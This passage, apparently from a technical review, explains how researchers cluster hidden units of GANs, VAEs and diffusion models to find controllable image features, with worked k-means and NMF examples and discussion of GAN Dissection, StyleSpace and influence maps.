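# Clustering hidden units to find controllable features in generative networks

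## Generators, hidden units and what clustering does

A generative network is a neural network that produces new images, sounds or text resembling its training examples. It has thousands of hidden units, which are internal variables it computes between its input and its output. Nobody assigns these units meanings such as "window" or "nose", but if some units come to represent such features during training, people could gain some control over the output by changing those units' values while the network runs. One way to look for these units is clustering, which groups items by similarity without using labels. Researchers can group similar units, change a whole group at once, and see how the output changes.

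Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, used labelled object masks to search for meaningful units one by one. They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, which is a reason to look for groups. The layers they studied had 512 units, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, too many to try. Labels can narrow the search, and clustering narrows it without them, but the groups it finds may not mean anything to a person.

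### Three ways to turn noise into an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks during training. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, and wrote the contest as

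$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Updates to $D$ increase this quantity by making $D$ better at separating real images from generated ones, and updates to $G$ decrease it. After training, the discriminator is no longer used. Generating an image means drawing a new $z$ and running the generator once.

The decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) does the same job at generation time, code in and image out, but gets there by a different kind of training. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, paired it with an encoder, which turns a training image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes. The decoder receives a code from that distribution and has to reconstruct $x$. Training maximizes

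$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)).$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder's distributions for straying from a fixed prior $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian. That penalty is the reason one can later throw the encoder away, draw $z$ from the Gaussian, and expect a sensible image: the decoder has had practice on codes from roughly that region. (Keeping the encoder is useful too, since it supplies a code for a real photograph.)

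Diffusion models work differently. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed Gaussian noise into training images and trained a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise $x_T$, an array of the same size as the image, and repeats one step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t \eta.$$

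Each step predicts the noise in the current array, subtracts a scaled portion of it, and rescales the result. Every step but the last then adds a little fresh noise $\eta$. The constants $\alpha_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from a fixed schedule. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ steps, though some newer models need only a few.

In a GAN or a VAE decoder, a hidden unit takes its values once per image. A diffusion model runs the same network repeatedly, so the same unit takes new values at each step, and an experimenter who wants to change a hidden unit has to decide at which steps to intervene.

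### Layers, channels and activation maps

All of these networks compute in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Bau and colleagues split a generator at a chosen layer. The first part computes an intermediate result $r = h(z)$, and the second turns it into the image, $x = f(r)$. Everything visible in the image must be present in $r$ in some form, and the open question is how $r$ encodes it. Researchers can also intervene at the split by overwriting part of $r$ before $f$ computes the image, leaving the weights of $f$ unchanged.

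In a convolutional generator, $r$ is a stack of grids, one per channel. A channel's activation map is its grid of values for one generated sample. The grid is typically coarser than the image, so each cell corresponds to a patch of pixels. A layer with 512 channels on a 32×32 grid holds 524,288 numbers per image. The two natural ways to divide them are by channel, which gives 512 maps of 1,024 numbers, and by position, which gives 1,024 lists of 512 numbers, each containing the values of all the channels at one position.

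Diffusion transformers, a recent type of image generator, have no convolutional grid, but their hidden states can be sliced in the same way. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden state as a table of tokens by channels, in which the image tokens keep the spatial layout of the compressed image. Arranging the image-token values from one column back into a grid therefore also gives an activation map.

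### What counts as a controllable feature

Suppose that doubling the values of a group of channels puts a smile on generated faces. The smile is a controllable feature if people can name the change, the intervention produces it predictably across samples, and the rest of the face stays mostly the same. A group can fail any of these tests. It may alter every image in a way nobody can describe, or it may add blond hair along with the smile. The effect may also be predictable for some objects in a scene but not others. In Bau and colleagues' generated conference rooms, ablating 20 units erased most of the people, while the same treatment only shrank the chairs.

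An edit that changes only the target region can look wrong, because a pasted nose doesn't fit a head that faces a slightly different way. Collins, Bala and colleagues, who transferred parts between generated images in *Editing in Style* (2020), concluded that a natural result requires some change elsewhere. How much change outside the target region counts as failure is therefore a judgement, and it varies between experiments.

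### The common procedure

Nearly all clustering experiments on generators follow the same four steps.

1. Choose a descriptor, the vector that represents each item in the comparison. For a channel this could be its activation map, or an influence map, which records the output pixels that change when someone replaces the channel's values.
2. Choose a distance and an algorithm. Ordinary Euclidean distance separates a faint copy of a pattern from a strong one. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and treats the two copies as identical.
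3. Form K groups. The researcher usually sets K. Collins and colleagues picked both K and the layer by looking at the resulting maps, which took them minutes.
4. Intervene on a group and inspect the output. One can set its channels to zero (ablation), scale them, or copy in their values from another sample (hybridization).

Only the fourth step is about control. The first three show which channels are similar, but similar channels may not do anything useful together.

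### k-means, by hand

The algorithm that turns up most often in step 3 is k-means. It represents each group $S_k$ by a centre $c_k$ and looks for groups that make the total squared distance from items to centres small:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in S_k} \|x_i - c_k\|^2.$$

After choosing K starting centres, the algorithm alternates between two steps. The assignment step puts each item $x_i$ in the group with the nearest centre. The update step moves each centre to the mean of its group, $c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} x_i$. Neither step can raise $J$, because the assignment step minimises each item's distance to its centre, and the mean is the point with the least total squared distance to a group's members. The algorithm stops when an assignment step changes nothing.

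Take four invented channels with 2×2 activation maps, written out as lists of four numbers.

| Channel | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

A and B clearly belong together because both are active in the top row, and C and D because both are active in the bottom row. With K = 2, we deliberately start badly, using A and B as the two initial centres.

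In the first assignment, A and B are each at their own centre. The squared distance from C to A is 81 + 49 + 81 + 81 = 292, and from C to B it is 64 + 64 + 64 + 81 = 273, so C joins B. The squared distance from D to A is 273, and from D to B it is 260, so D also joins B. The groups are {A} and {B, C, D}, and $J$ = 273 + 260 = 533.

In the first update, the centre of {A} stays at (9, 8, 0, 0), and the other centre moves to the mean of B, C and D, which is (3, 3.33, 6, 6). $J$ falls to about 178.7.

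In the second assignment step, B is at squared distance 3 from A's centre and about 118 from its own, so it joins A's group. C and D don't move. The groups are now {A, B} and {C, D}, and $J$ is about 63.6.

The second update moves the centres to (8.5, 8.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 8.5, 9). Each channel is now at squared distance 0.75 from its centre, so $J$ = 3. A third assignment changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

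The algorithm recovered from that start, but it doesn't always. If it starts instead with the groups {A, C} and {B, D}, both means are exactly (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5), so every channel is equally far from both centres. If ties leave channels in place, the algorithm halts at once with $J$ = 276. Real data rarely produce a perfect tie, but k-means can still stop at a poor grouping. The usual remedy is to run it from many starts and keep the result with the lowest $J$.

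### Clustering channels, or clustering positions

The example compared the rows of the table. Comparing the columns instead gives a second design. The two are easy to confuse because both may use k-means on the same layer and both end with a set of channels to change.

When the items are columns, each one is an image position described by its values across all channels. The top left position is (9, 8, 0, 1), the top right is (8, 9, 1, 0), and the two bottom positions are (0, 1, 9, 8) and (0, 0, 9, 9). Clustering with K = 2 splits the image into a top region and a bottom region. No channel belongs to a group yet. A further calculation has to find the channels that serve each region, and Collins and colleagues scored channel $c$ for region $k$ by

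$$M_{k,c} = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} A_{n,c,h,w}^2 \, U_{n,k,h,w},$$

where $A$ holds the activations (standardized for each channel), $U$ is 1 where a position belongs to region $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and the sum runs over $N$ images and an $H \times W$ grid. So it is the channel's squared activation, counted only inside the region and divided by the total number of positions. On the raw toy numbers, A scores 36.25 for the top and 0 for the bottom.

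The two designs agree on these four channels but differ if we add a fifth channel E with the map (5, 5, 5, 5). Clustering channels has to put E in one group. E joins C and D because its squared distance to their centre is 68.75, slightly less than the 69.75 to the centre of A and B. Any later intervention on "the bottom group" will then alter the top of the image too. Clustering positions gives E a score of 12.5 for each region, which correctly shows that it contributes to both. However, clustering positions finds only regions, so it has no cluster for a property such as lighting or age that is spread over the whole picture. Clustering channels could in principle group the channels that govern such a property, given a suitable descriptor.

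### Two scores, and what they miss

Papers in this area report two numbers again and again. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much one set of images resembles another. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, who introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), fed real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the features in its last pooling layer. With mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for the generated features, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones,

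$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

For a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A smaller value indicates greater similarity.

FID does not measure control. An intervention that does nothing leaves it unchanged, which looks like a perfect score for preserving realism. FID is also not fully reliable as a measure of realism. Collins and colleagues measured 4.4 for unedited output and 5.4 for their edited faces, but also 5.4 for a rival copy-and-paste method whose results looked plainly unrealistic. This may be partly because the classifier behind FID learned its features from the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that matching the mix of ImageNet classes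 between two sets of images can cut FID substantially without improving any image. Sample size also matters. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) puts the usual requirement above 50,000 images and warns that smaller sets can inflate the score. FID remains in use because human studies are slow and expensive, which is a fair reason to report it but not to rely on it alone.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two regions match by dividing the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0 to 1, and mIoU is its mean over images or classes. To score a channel, one enlarges its activation map to image size, keeps the cells above a threshold, and compares them with a mask of, say, all the tree pixels. The score depends on the threshold. If the mask is the top row of the toy image, channel B scores 1 with a threshold of 5, but only 2/3 with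 a threshold of 0.5, because the stray 1 at the bottom left then counts.

The size of the region matters too. Two unrelated masks that each cover a random half of the image will overlap with an IoU of about 1/3, while chance overlap for small objects is close to zero. The same score can therefore be well above chance for a small object and no better than chance for a large region. The reference mask usually comes from another network, and IoU then measures agreement with that network, including its mistakes. Most importantly for anyone looking for controls, IoU measures a correlation. Bau and colleagues pointed out that a unit can track an object closely without causing it to appear, so they switched units off and on to test for a causal effect.

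## Single units found with labels: GAN Dissection and StyleSpace

Clustering was meant to replace an approach that starts from a list of named things, such as trees or smiles, and looks for the hidden units that go with each. The names come from other networks trained on labelled images. Two studies applied this approach to GANs, GAN Dissection on scenes and StyleSpace mostly on faces, and clustering has to be judged against their results.

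### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues studied three variants of Progressive GAN, a convolutional generator, trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and churches. To get object masks without drawing them by hand, they ran a segmentation network on each generated image. The network can assign pixels to 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that a unit could match, for example, the top half of a person.

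They computed the IoU between each unit's enlarged activation map and each class's mask over many images, using the most informative threshold:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t\,;\; s_c)}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c)}.$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map and $s_c$ is the mask. The numerator is the mutual information, which is how much knowing which pixels pass the threshold reduces uncertainty about the mask. The denominator is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 1 if the thresholded map and the mask determine each other exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

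One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours, shapes and viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas. Most units that matched objects in that generator were in layers 4 to 7 of 14. The first layer had almost none, and units from layer 10 onward matched materials, edges and colours.

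A unit counted as a match if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its map agreed with the mask on more than 75% of pixels. This is a low bar, since two unrelated masks that each cover a random tenth of the image already reach an IoU of about 0.053 and agree on 82% of pixels. A comparison with human judgement gives better support for the labels, though only for units that people could name. Crowd workers described the image patches that most activated each of 512 units, and for 201 units at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The method gave 154 of these a confident label, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. The other 47 included a unit for the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some images. The method missed it because it can only find concepts that the segmentation network has labels for.

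### Switching units off and on

To test for causes, Bau and colleagues took a set of units $U$ and intervened at chosen grid positions $P$. Ablating them there gave an image $x_a$. Insertion set each unit to its average activation at places where the generator draws the object, which gave an image $x_i$. The average causal effect of $U$ on class $c$ is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)],$$

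the share of the tested area that shows the object after insertion, minus the share after ablation. Dividing by the object's usual share makes rare and common objects comparable. Suppose trees usually cover 20% of the tested area, 50% after insertion and 8% after ablation. The effect is then 0.42, or 2.1 after the division. For ablation alone, the paper gives the portion of the object's pixels that disappear, which would be 60% here.

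To choose $U$, GAN Dissection gave every unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that set the strength of the intervention. It optimized all the coefficients together by gradient descent to increase the effect, with a penalty to keep them small. Each coefficient started at a value proportional to the unit's IoU, and the 20 units with the highest final coefficients formed the set. GAN Dissection therefore also finds groups of units, but it does so with the help of labels, one object class at a time.

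Ablating sets of 20 units removed most curtains and windows from conference rooms, but windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suspected that the generator had learned that bedrooms must have windows. But because the set size was fixed at 20, windows would also be harder to remove from bedrooms if more units helped draw them there.

Insertion depended heavily on the surroundings. Switching on 20 door units at a spot on a church wall produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the building. The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. It had a weaker effect on later layers in those places, so later layers can suppress changes that don't fit the scene. A group of units may therefore look ineffective in a test of control because the experimenter tried it in an unsuitable place.

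### Units that cause flaws

The most practical experiment targeted artefacts, the visible flaws in generated images. A person looked at the ten images that most activated each of 512 units and could pick out 20 artefact units in about ten minutes. Ablating them cut FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random ablation. The FID figures come from 10,000 images that strongly activated the artefact units, so they measure the repair of bad images rather than improvement in the generator's average output.

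Bau and colleagues also tried to find these units automatically. They scored each unit by the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. The 20 worst units by this score included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found cases that this kind of ranking misses. They labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed, trained a classifier on them, and used its heat maps as rough masks of the flaws. They then ranked units by IoU with those masks. On 1,000 flawed church images, ablating the units ranked worst by FID lowered the overall FID from 46.95 to 40.66, while ablating the units chosen by their own ranking lowered it to 32.82. On flawed faces, the FID-based ablation worsened FID from 36.16 to 44.37.

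Ablating the top 20 units from either ranking did not remove one kind of texture error from the churches, because several units produced it and neither top 20 contained them all. Tousi and colleagues removed the error by ablating 15 units that shared it. Ablating more units from the top of the ranking reduced the flaws but also degraded the trees and buildings. This is fairly direct evidence for grouping units, because 15 chosen for their shared effect worked better than 20 chosen for their individual scores.

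### One channel, one attribute

StyleGAN2, a later GAN, turns the latent code $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ of 512 numbers. It then uses $w$ to compute a style parameter for each channel, an adjustable number that scales the channel across its whole grid. A generator of 1024×1024 images has 9,088 style parameters, which together make up StyleSpace. Of these, 6,048 act on the layers that build the image and 3,040 on small layers that convert the result to colours.

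Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, first compared StyleSpace with $z$ and $w$. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers (smiling, grey hair and so on), keeping the 31 attributes that were common enough. They trained regressors to predict the attributes from the numbers in each space, then gave each space three scores with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

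| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

StyleSpace clearly scores best, but a completeness of 0.87 doesn't rule out redundancy. The generator computes all 9,088 style parameters from the same 512 numbers, so many of them must carry overlapping information, and a regressor may use only one of those that overlap.

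The next step was to find where each channel acts. Wu and colleagues computed a gradient map $G_u$, which records how much each pixel would change if channel $u$'s style parameter moved slightly. This is closer to a causal test than an activation map is. For a region $M_c$ such as the hair, they kept as many of the strongest pixels as the region contains and computed

$$OC_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}.$$

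Squaring the denominator favours small regions, where a large overlap is less likely to occur by chance. A channel counted as locally active if the same region scored highest in most of 1,000 images, and did so at least twice as often as any other region.

By this test, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels in the face generator were locally active (30.9%), as were 421 of 5,376 in a bedroom generator (7.8%) and 913 of 5,952 in a car generator (15.3%). None of the colour channels passed. However, people cannot always name a local effect. Wu and colleagues judged 19 of the 20 most localised eyebrow channels to be meaningful controls, but only 6 of the top 20 for the eyes.

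To find a channel for a given attribute, StyleSpace used 1,000 faces that had it. It ranked channels by how far the average style parameter for those faces lay from the average for all faces, relative to the spread within the group, and the top 30 were then examined by hand. For 16 of 26 attributes, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair, this search found at least one channel that changed the attribute and little else. It found none for the other 10, which included looking young and having big lips. For two of those 10, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows, it missed channels that the earlier test for local regions had already found.

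The method needs few labels. For the three attributes tested, 20 example faces were enough to put a correct channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, provided the search was limited to channels active in the right region. According to the classifiers, the edits for gender, grey hair and lipstick also changed other attributes less than two rival methods did.

### Whether groups are necessary

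If every attribute had a single controlling channel, as smiling does, clustering would do little more than save some labelling. But when several units have the same effect, testing them one at a time can miss all of them. For example, if either of two units is enough to produce a window, ablating only one leaves the window in place. Both units then appear to have no effect, although ablating them together would remove the window.

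There are signs of this in Progressive GANs. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a kitchen generator whose peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would have a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, presumably using other units. In a church generator, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. Those units are only 4% of the layer, so trees depend heavily on a few units, but almost half of the tree area remained without them.

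The case for redundancy in StyleGAN2 is weaker. In *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022) call the model's channels redundant and point out that over 300 of them control hair, but channels that act on the same region can have different effects. Wu and colleagues found eight channels for bangs and judged that each produced a different hairstyle. Three of those eight are also among the four they list for a receding hairline, so even here channels and attributes don't match one to one.

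I think the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

The StyleSpace experiments show that adjusting one channel can be enough to change an attribute. One channel can add a smile, for example, even if other channels also affect smiles. Ablation instead tests whether the generator can still draw an object without certain units. The evidence therefore often favours using a single channel to adjust an attribute, but a group of units to remove an object or a flaw completely. Broad attributes also need groups. Wu and colleagues concluded that making a face look younger takes several channels, because age shows in wrinkles, glasses and grey hair at once.

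### Single units in later generators

Researchers have since had much the same dispute about diffusion models. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that switching off a few neurons made a model reproduce memorised training images far less, while switching off random neurons had no noticeable effect. *Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that the memories are so local, partly because different methods pick inconsistent sets of weights for the same image.

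Results for ordinary concepts are mixed too. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. Switching off 23 neurons removed the style of Van Gogh, but may also have weakened unrelated concepts somewhat, since one neuron can contribute to several. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) raises the same problem. When the 14 neurons identified for dogs were switched off, the model could still draw dogs.

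Some single units seem to have stable meanings. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes units that represent the same concepts across diverse networks. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted such shared units in models of different sizes. They ran images from diffusion transformers through recognition networks and paired units across the two models when each was the other's closest match. The number of pairs grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has only about four times as many shared ones.

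Dravid and colleagues also had a language model judge whether units in OpenCLIP, one of the recognition networks, responded to a single visual feature. In larger versions of the network, a larger share of the shared units did, but a smaller share of the rest. The test did not examine generators. If the same pattern holds in them, larger models will contain more units that a label search can identify cleanly, but those units will make up a smaller share of all units.

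## Channels grouped by the pixels they change

A label search can only find units for things that someone has already named, but channels can also be compared by their effects, without labels. One way is to replace each channel's values, record which pixels change, and group the channels that change the same pixels. Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf (2018) built a clustering method on this idea in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* and tried it on generators of faces and animals. In their title, a counterfactual is the image that a generator would have produced from the same latent code if some of its channels had taken other values.

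They also defined the conditions a group of channels must meet to count as a separate part of the network. The definition is stricter than their experiments could check, but it explains why they intervened as they did.

### What a module is

Suppose a few channels of a face generator seem to control the hair. Overwriting them with arbitrary values may ruin the image, because a large value in one channel can saturate many units in later layers and leave an artefact. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if it always produces an image that the generator could have produced without it.

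They also distinguish extrinsic disentanglement, which concerns the numbers in the latent code, from intrinsic disentanglement, which concerns hidden units. A change to the image is intrinsically disentangled with respect to a group of channels if altering only that group can produce it. In an earlier workshop paper, Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf (2018) applied the idea to weights spread over several layers and found that training could increase this kind of modularity.

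For the formal version, let $v$ be the values of all the channels in a layer, $Y(v)$ the image that the later layers compute from them, and $\mathcal{Y}_M$ the set of all images that the generator $M$ can produce. Let $T$ be a continuous transformation that turns every image in $\mathcal{Y}_M$ into an image in $\mathcal{Y}_M$. It is intrinsically disentangled with respect to a group of channels $\mathcal{E}$ if there is a transformation $T'$ of the layer such that

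$$T(Y(v)) = Y(T'(v)),$$

where $T'$ changes only the channels in $\mathcal{E}$. Overwriting $\mathcal{E}$ changes only $\mathcal{E}$ by construction, so all that remains to check is whether the new images stay in $\mathcal{Y}_M$. Besserve and colleagues accordingly proved that a counterfactual of this kind is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled. The proof assumes that no two latent codes give the same image, which is hard to verify in a trained network.

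Faithfulness is a property of one intervention. A module is a group of channels that can take any of its usual values without forcing a change in the rest. Let $\mathcal{V}_M$ be the set of all combinations of values that the layer takes as the latent code varies, $\mathcal{V}_M^{\mathcal{E}}$ the combinations that occur within $\mathcal{E}$, and $\mathcal{V}_M^{\overline{\mathcal{E}}}$ the combinations that occur in the remaining channels. Then $\mathcal{E}$ is a module if

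$$\mathcal{V}_M = \mathcal{V}_M^{\mathcal{E}} \times \mathcal{V}_M^{\overline{\mathcal{E}}}.$$

The cross denotes the Cartesian product, the set of all possible pairs. For example, a layer might have two channels, one that is 1 for long hair and 0 for short, and another that is 1 for a hat and 0 for no hat. If the generator produces all four pairs, each channel is a module. If it never produces long hair with a hat, the pair (1, 1) is missing and neither channel is a module.

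Only the possible combinations matter here, not their frequencies. Hats and long hair could be strongly correlated and still form two modules, as long as the generator sometimes draws them together. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, the version of the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020) give this point more prominence. They argue that earlier work relied on statistical independence to separate latent factors and that this requirement can be "advantageously relaxed". The claim in the 2018 abstract covered plain VAE and GAN generators of faces, while the ICLR abstract extends it to "a variety of generative models" and adds two applications, style transfer and the testing of image classifiers. The claim about modularity is similarly limited in both abstracts. The generators achieve it "to some degree"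 in the first and "to a certain degree" in the second.

A group of channels is certain to be a module if it and the remaining channels depend on separate coordinates of the latent code. Real generators rarely meet this condition. The VAE in these experiments, for example, begins with a fully connected layer, which mixes every coordinate of the code into every channel. Researchers therefore have to look for modularity by experiment, and experiments can only support it indirectly. The VAE turns 128 numbers into a 64×64 colour image made of 12,288 numbers, so the images it can produce form a very thin surface in the space of all images. It is hard to check whether an edited face lies exactly on that surface, so in practice researchers check whether it looks like a face.

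### Making a hybrid

Besserve and colleagues intervene by hybridization, which works as follows.

1. Draw two latent codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and generate an image from each. These are Original 1 and Original 2. With a VAE, the encoder can supply the codes for two photographs instead.
2. While generating Original 2, record the values of the channels in $\mathcal{E}$.
3. Run the generator on $z_1$ again. At the chosen layer, overwrite the channels in $\mathcal{E}$ with the recorded values and leave the others alone.
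4. Let the later layers compute the image.

The result, written $Y^{\mathcal{E}}_{v(z_2)}(z_1)$, is Original 1 with one group of channels from Original 2. Copying has an advantage over ablation or scaling because the channels receive values that they do take together, and only their combination with the rest of the layer is new. If $\mathcal{E}$ is a module, this combination is also possible by definition, so every hybrid is an image that the generator could have produced. A page of good-looking hybrids doesn't prove that $\mathcal{E}$ is a module, because the combination has to be possible for every pair of codes.

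The procedure copies entire activation maps, including their spatial layout. If the person in Original 2 has their head turned, the hair will arrive in that pose whether or not it suits the face in Original 1. Centred face photographs keep this problem small. (Experiments on diffusion transformers use a similar transfer of channel values under the name of activation transport.)

### Influence maps

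An influence map summarises many hybrids. For every pixel, it gives the average size of the change between Original 1 and the hybrid:

$$IM(\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\,\left|Y^{\mathcal{E}}_{v(z_2)}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\right|\,\right].$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 in Original 1, and 150, 118 and 125 in hybrids with three different donors. The absolute changes are 30, 2 and 5, so the pixel's influence value for these three hybrids is their mean, about 12.3. Absolute values keep brightening and darkening from cancelling out. When $\mathcal{E}$ contains a single channel, Besserve and colleagues call the map of these values an elementary influence map, and they cluster these maps as descriptors of the channels.

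Later layers can spread or suppress a channel's effect, so a channel doesn't necessarily change the picture where its activation map is high. An influence map measures the change directly. StyleSpace's gradient maps also show causal effects, but only those of very small adjustments, while an influence map shows the effects of replacements as large as the natural differences between two samples.

Averaging over samples blurs an influence map when the feature's position varies. In tightly cropped portraits the eyes are in nearly the same place each time, so a channel that affects eyes gets a map with two bright spots. A channel that affects dogs in outdoor photographs would get a broad smear, because the dogs stand in different places. The maps measure a channel's effect, but they record only where the image changes, not how, so the method groups channels by location. A channel for hair colour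 and a channel for curls may have identical maps, and the clustering will then put them together.

### From maps to groups

Maps of individual channels in the VAE already looked specialised. Some channels mostly influenced fine features such as the eyes or mouth, and others mostly influenced the background or hair. To group the channels, Besserve and colleagues first smoothed each map by averaging over a small sliding window. They then set each pixel to 1 if its value was above the map's 75th percentile and to 0 otherwise. Finally, they flattened each binary map into one row of a matrix $S$, with one column per pixel.

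The percentile rule marks about a quarter of the pixels in every map. This stops strong channels from dominating the clustering, but it also gives a channel with almost no influence as many marked pixels as one that changes the whole face. A channel that only affects the mouth gets extra pixels to reach a quarter of the map, and a channel that affects everything loses three quarters of its area.

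The next step is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates $S$ by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$S \approx WH.$$

Each of the $K$ rows of $H$ is a template, a pattern over the pixels. Each channel's map is a sum of these templates, weighted by the channel's row of $W$. Since no entry of $W$ or $H$ is negative, one template cannot cancel part of another. NMF therefore tends to find patterns that look like parts of an image, which is why Besserve and colleagues chose it.

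A common way to compute the factorization starts from random positive entries and alternates two updates:

$$H \leftarrow H \odot \frac{W^\top S}{W^\top W H}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \odot \frac{S H^\top}{W H H^\top}.$$

The multiplication $\odot$ and the divisions work entry by entry. Each update multiplies non-negative entries by non-negative ratios, so the entries stay non-negative. Neither update increases the total squared error between $S$ and $WH$. As with k-means, different starting values can lead to different results.

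A small example uses an image with twelve pixels, so the percentile rule marks three in each map. The table leaves out the seven pixels that no map marks.

| Channel | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With $K = 2$, the first four channels have an exact factorization:

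$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two templates overlap at pixel c, which causes no problem. Channel 5 matches neither template. If the templates stay fixed, the weights that minimize the squared error are 0.125 for the first template and 0.625 for the second. A full run would also adjust the templates a little to fit channel 5. The method's last step assigns each channel to the template with the largest weight, so channel 5 joins channels 3 and 4.

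k-means would do the same here, since channel 5 is at squared distance 4 from the first pattern and 2 from the second. The difference is that NMF also supplies the 0.125, a record of partial membership, but the final assignment discards it. That loses real information in some cases, because Besserve and colleagues saw maps that spread over the regions of several clusters.

Comparing weights to find the largest makes sense only if the templates have a common scale, as the two above do. Doubling a template and halving its weights leaves the product $WH$ unchanged but can change which weight is largest.

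### When the factorization finds the true groups

Besserve and colleagues backed the method with a theorem about a simplified generator. It has $K$ independent latent numbers $Z_k$, each of which drives its own group of $n$ hidden units, and the image is a sum of the groups' contributions:

$$V_k = \sigma(a_k Z_k), \qquad Y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B_k V_k.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a strictly increasing activation function, and the entries of the vector $a_k$ are random. The matrix $B_k$ has random entries for a set of pixels $I_k$ and zeros elsewhere, so group $k$ can influence only those pixels. The image must have more pixels than there are hidden units.

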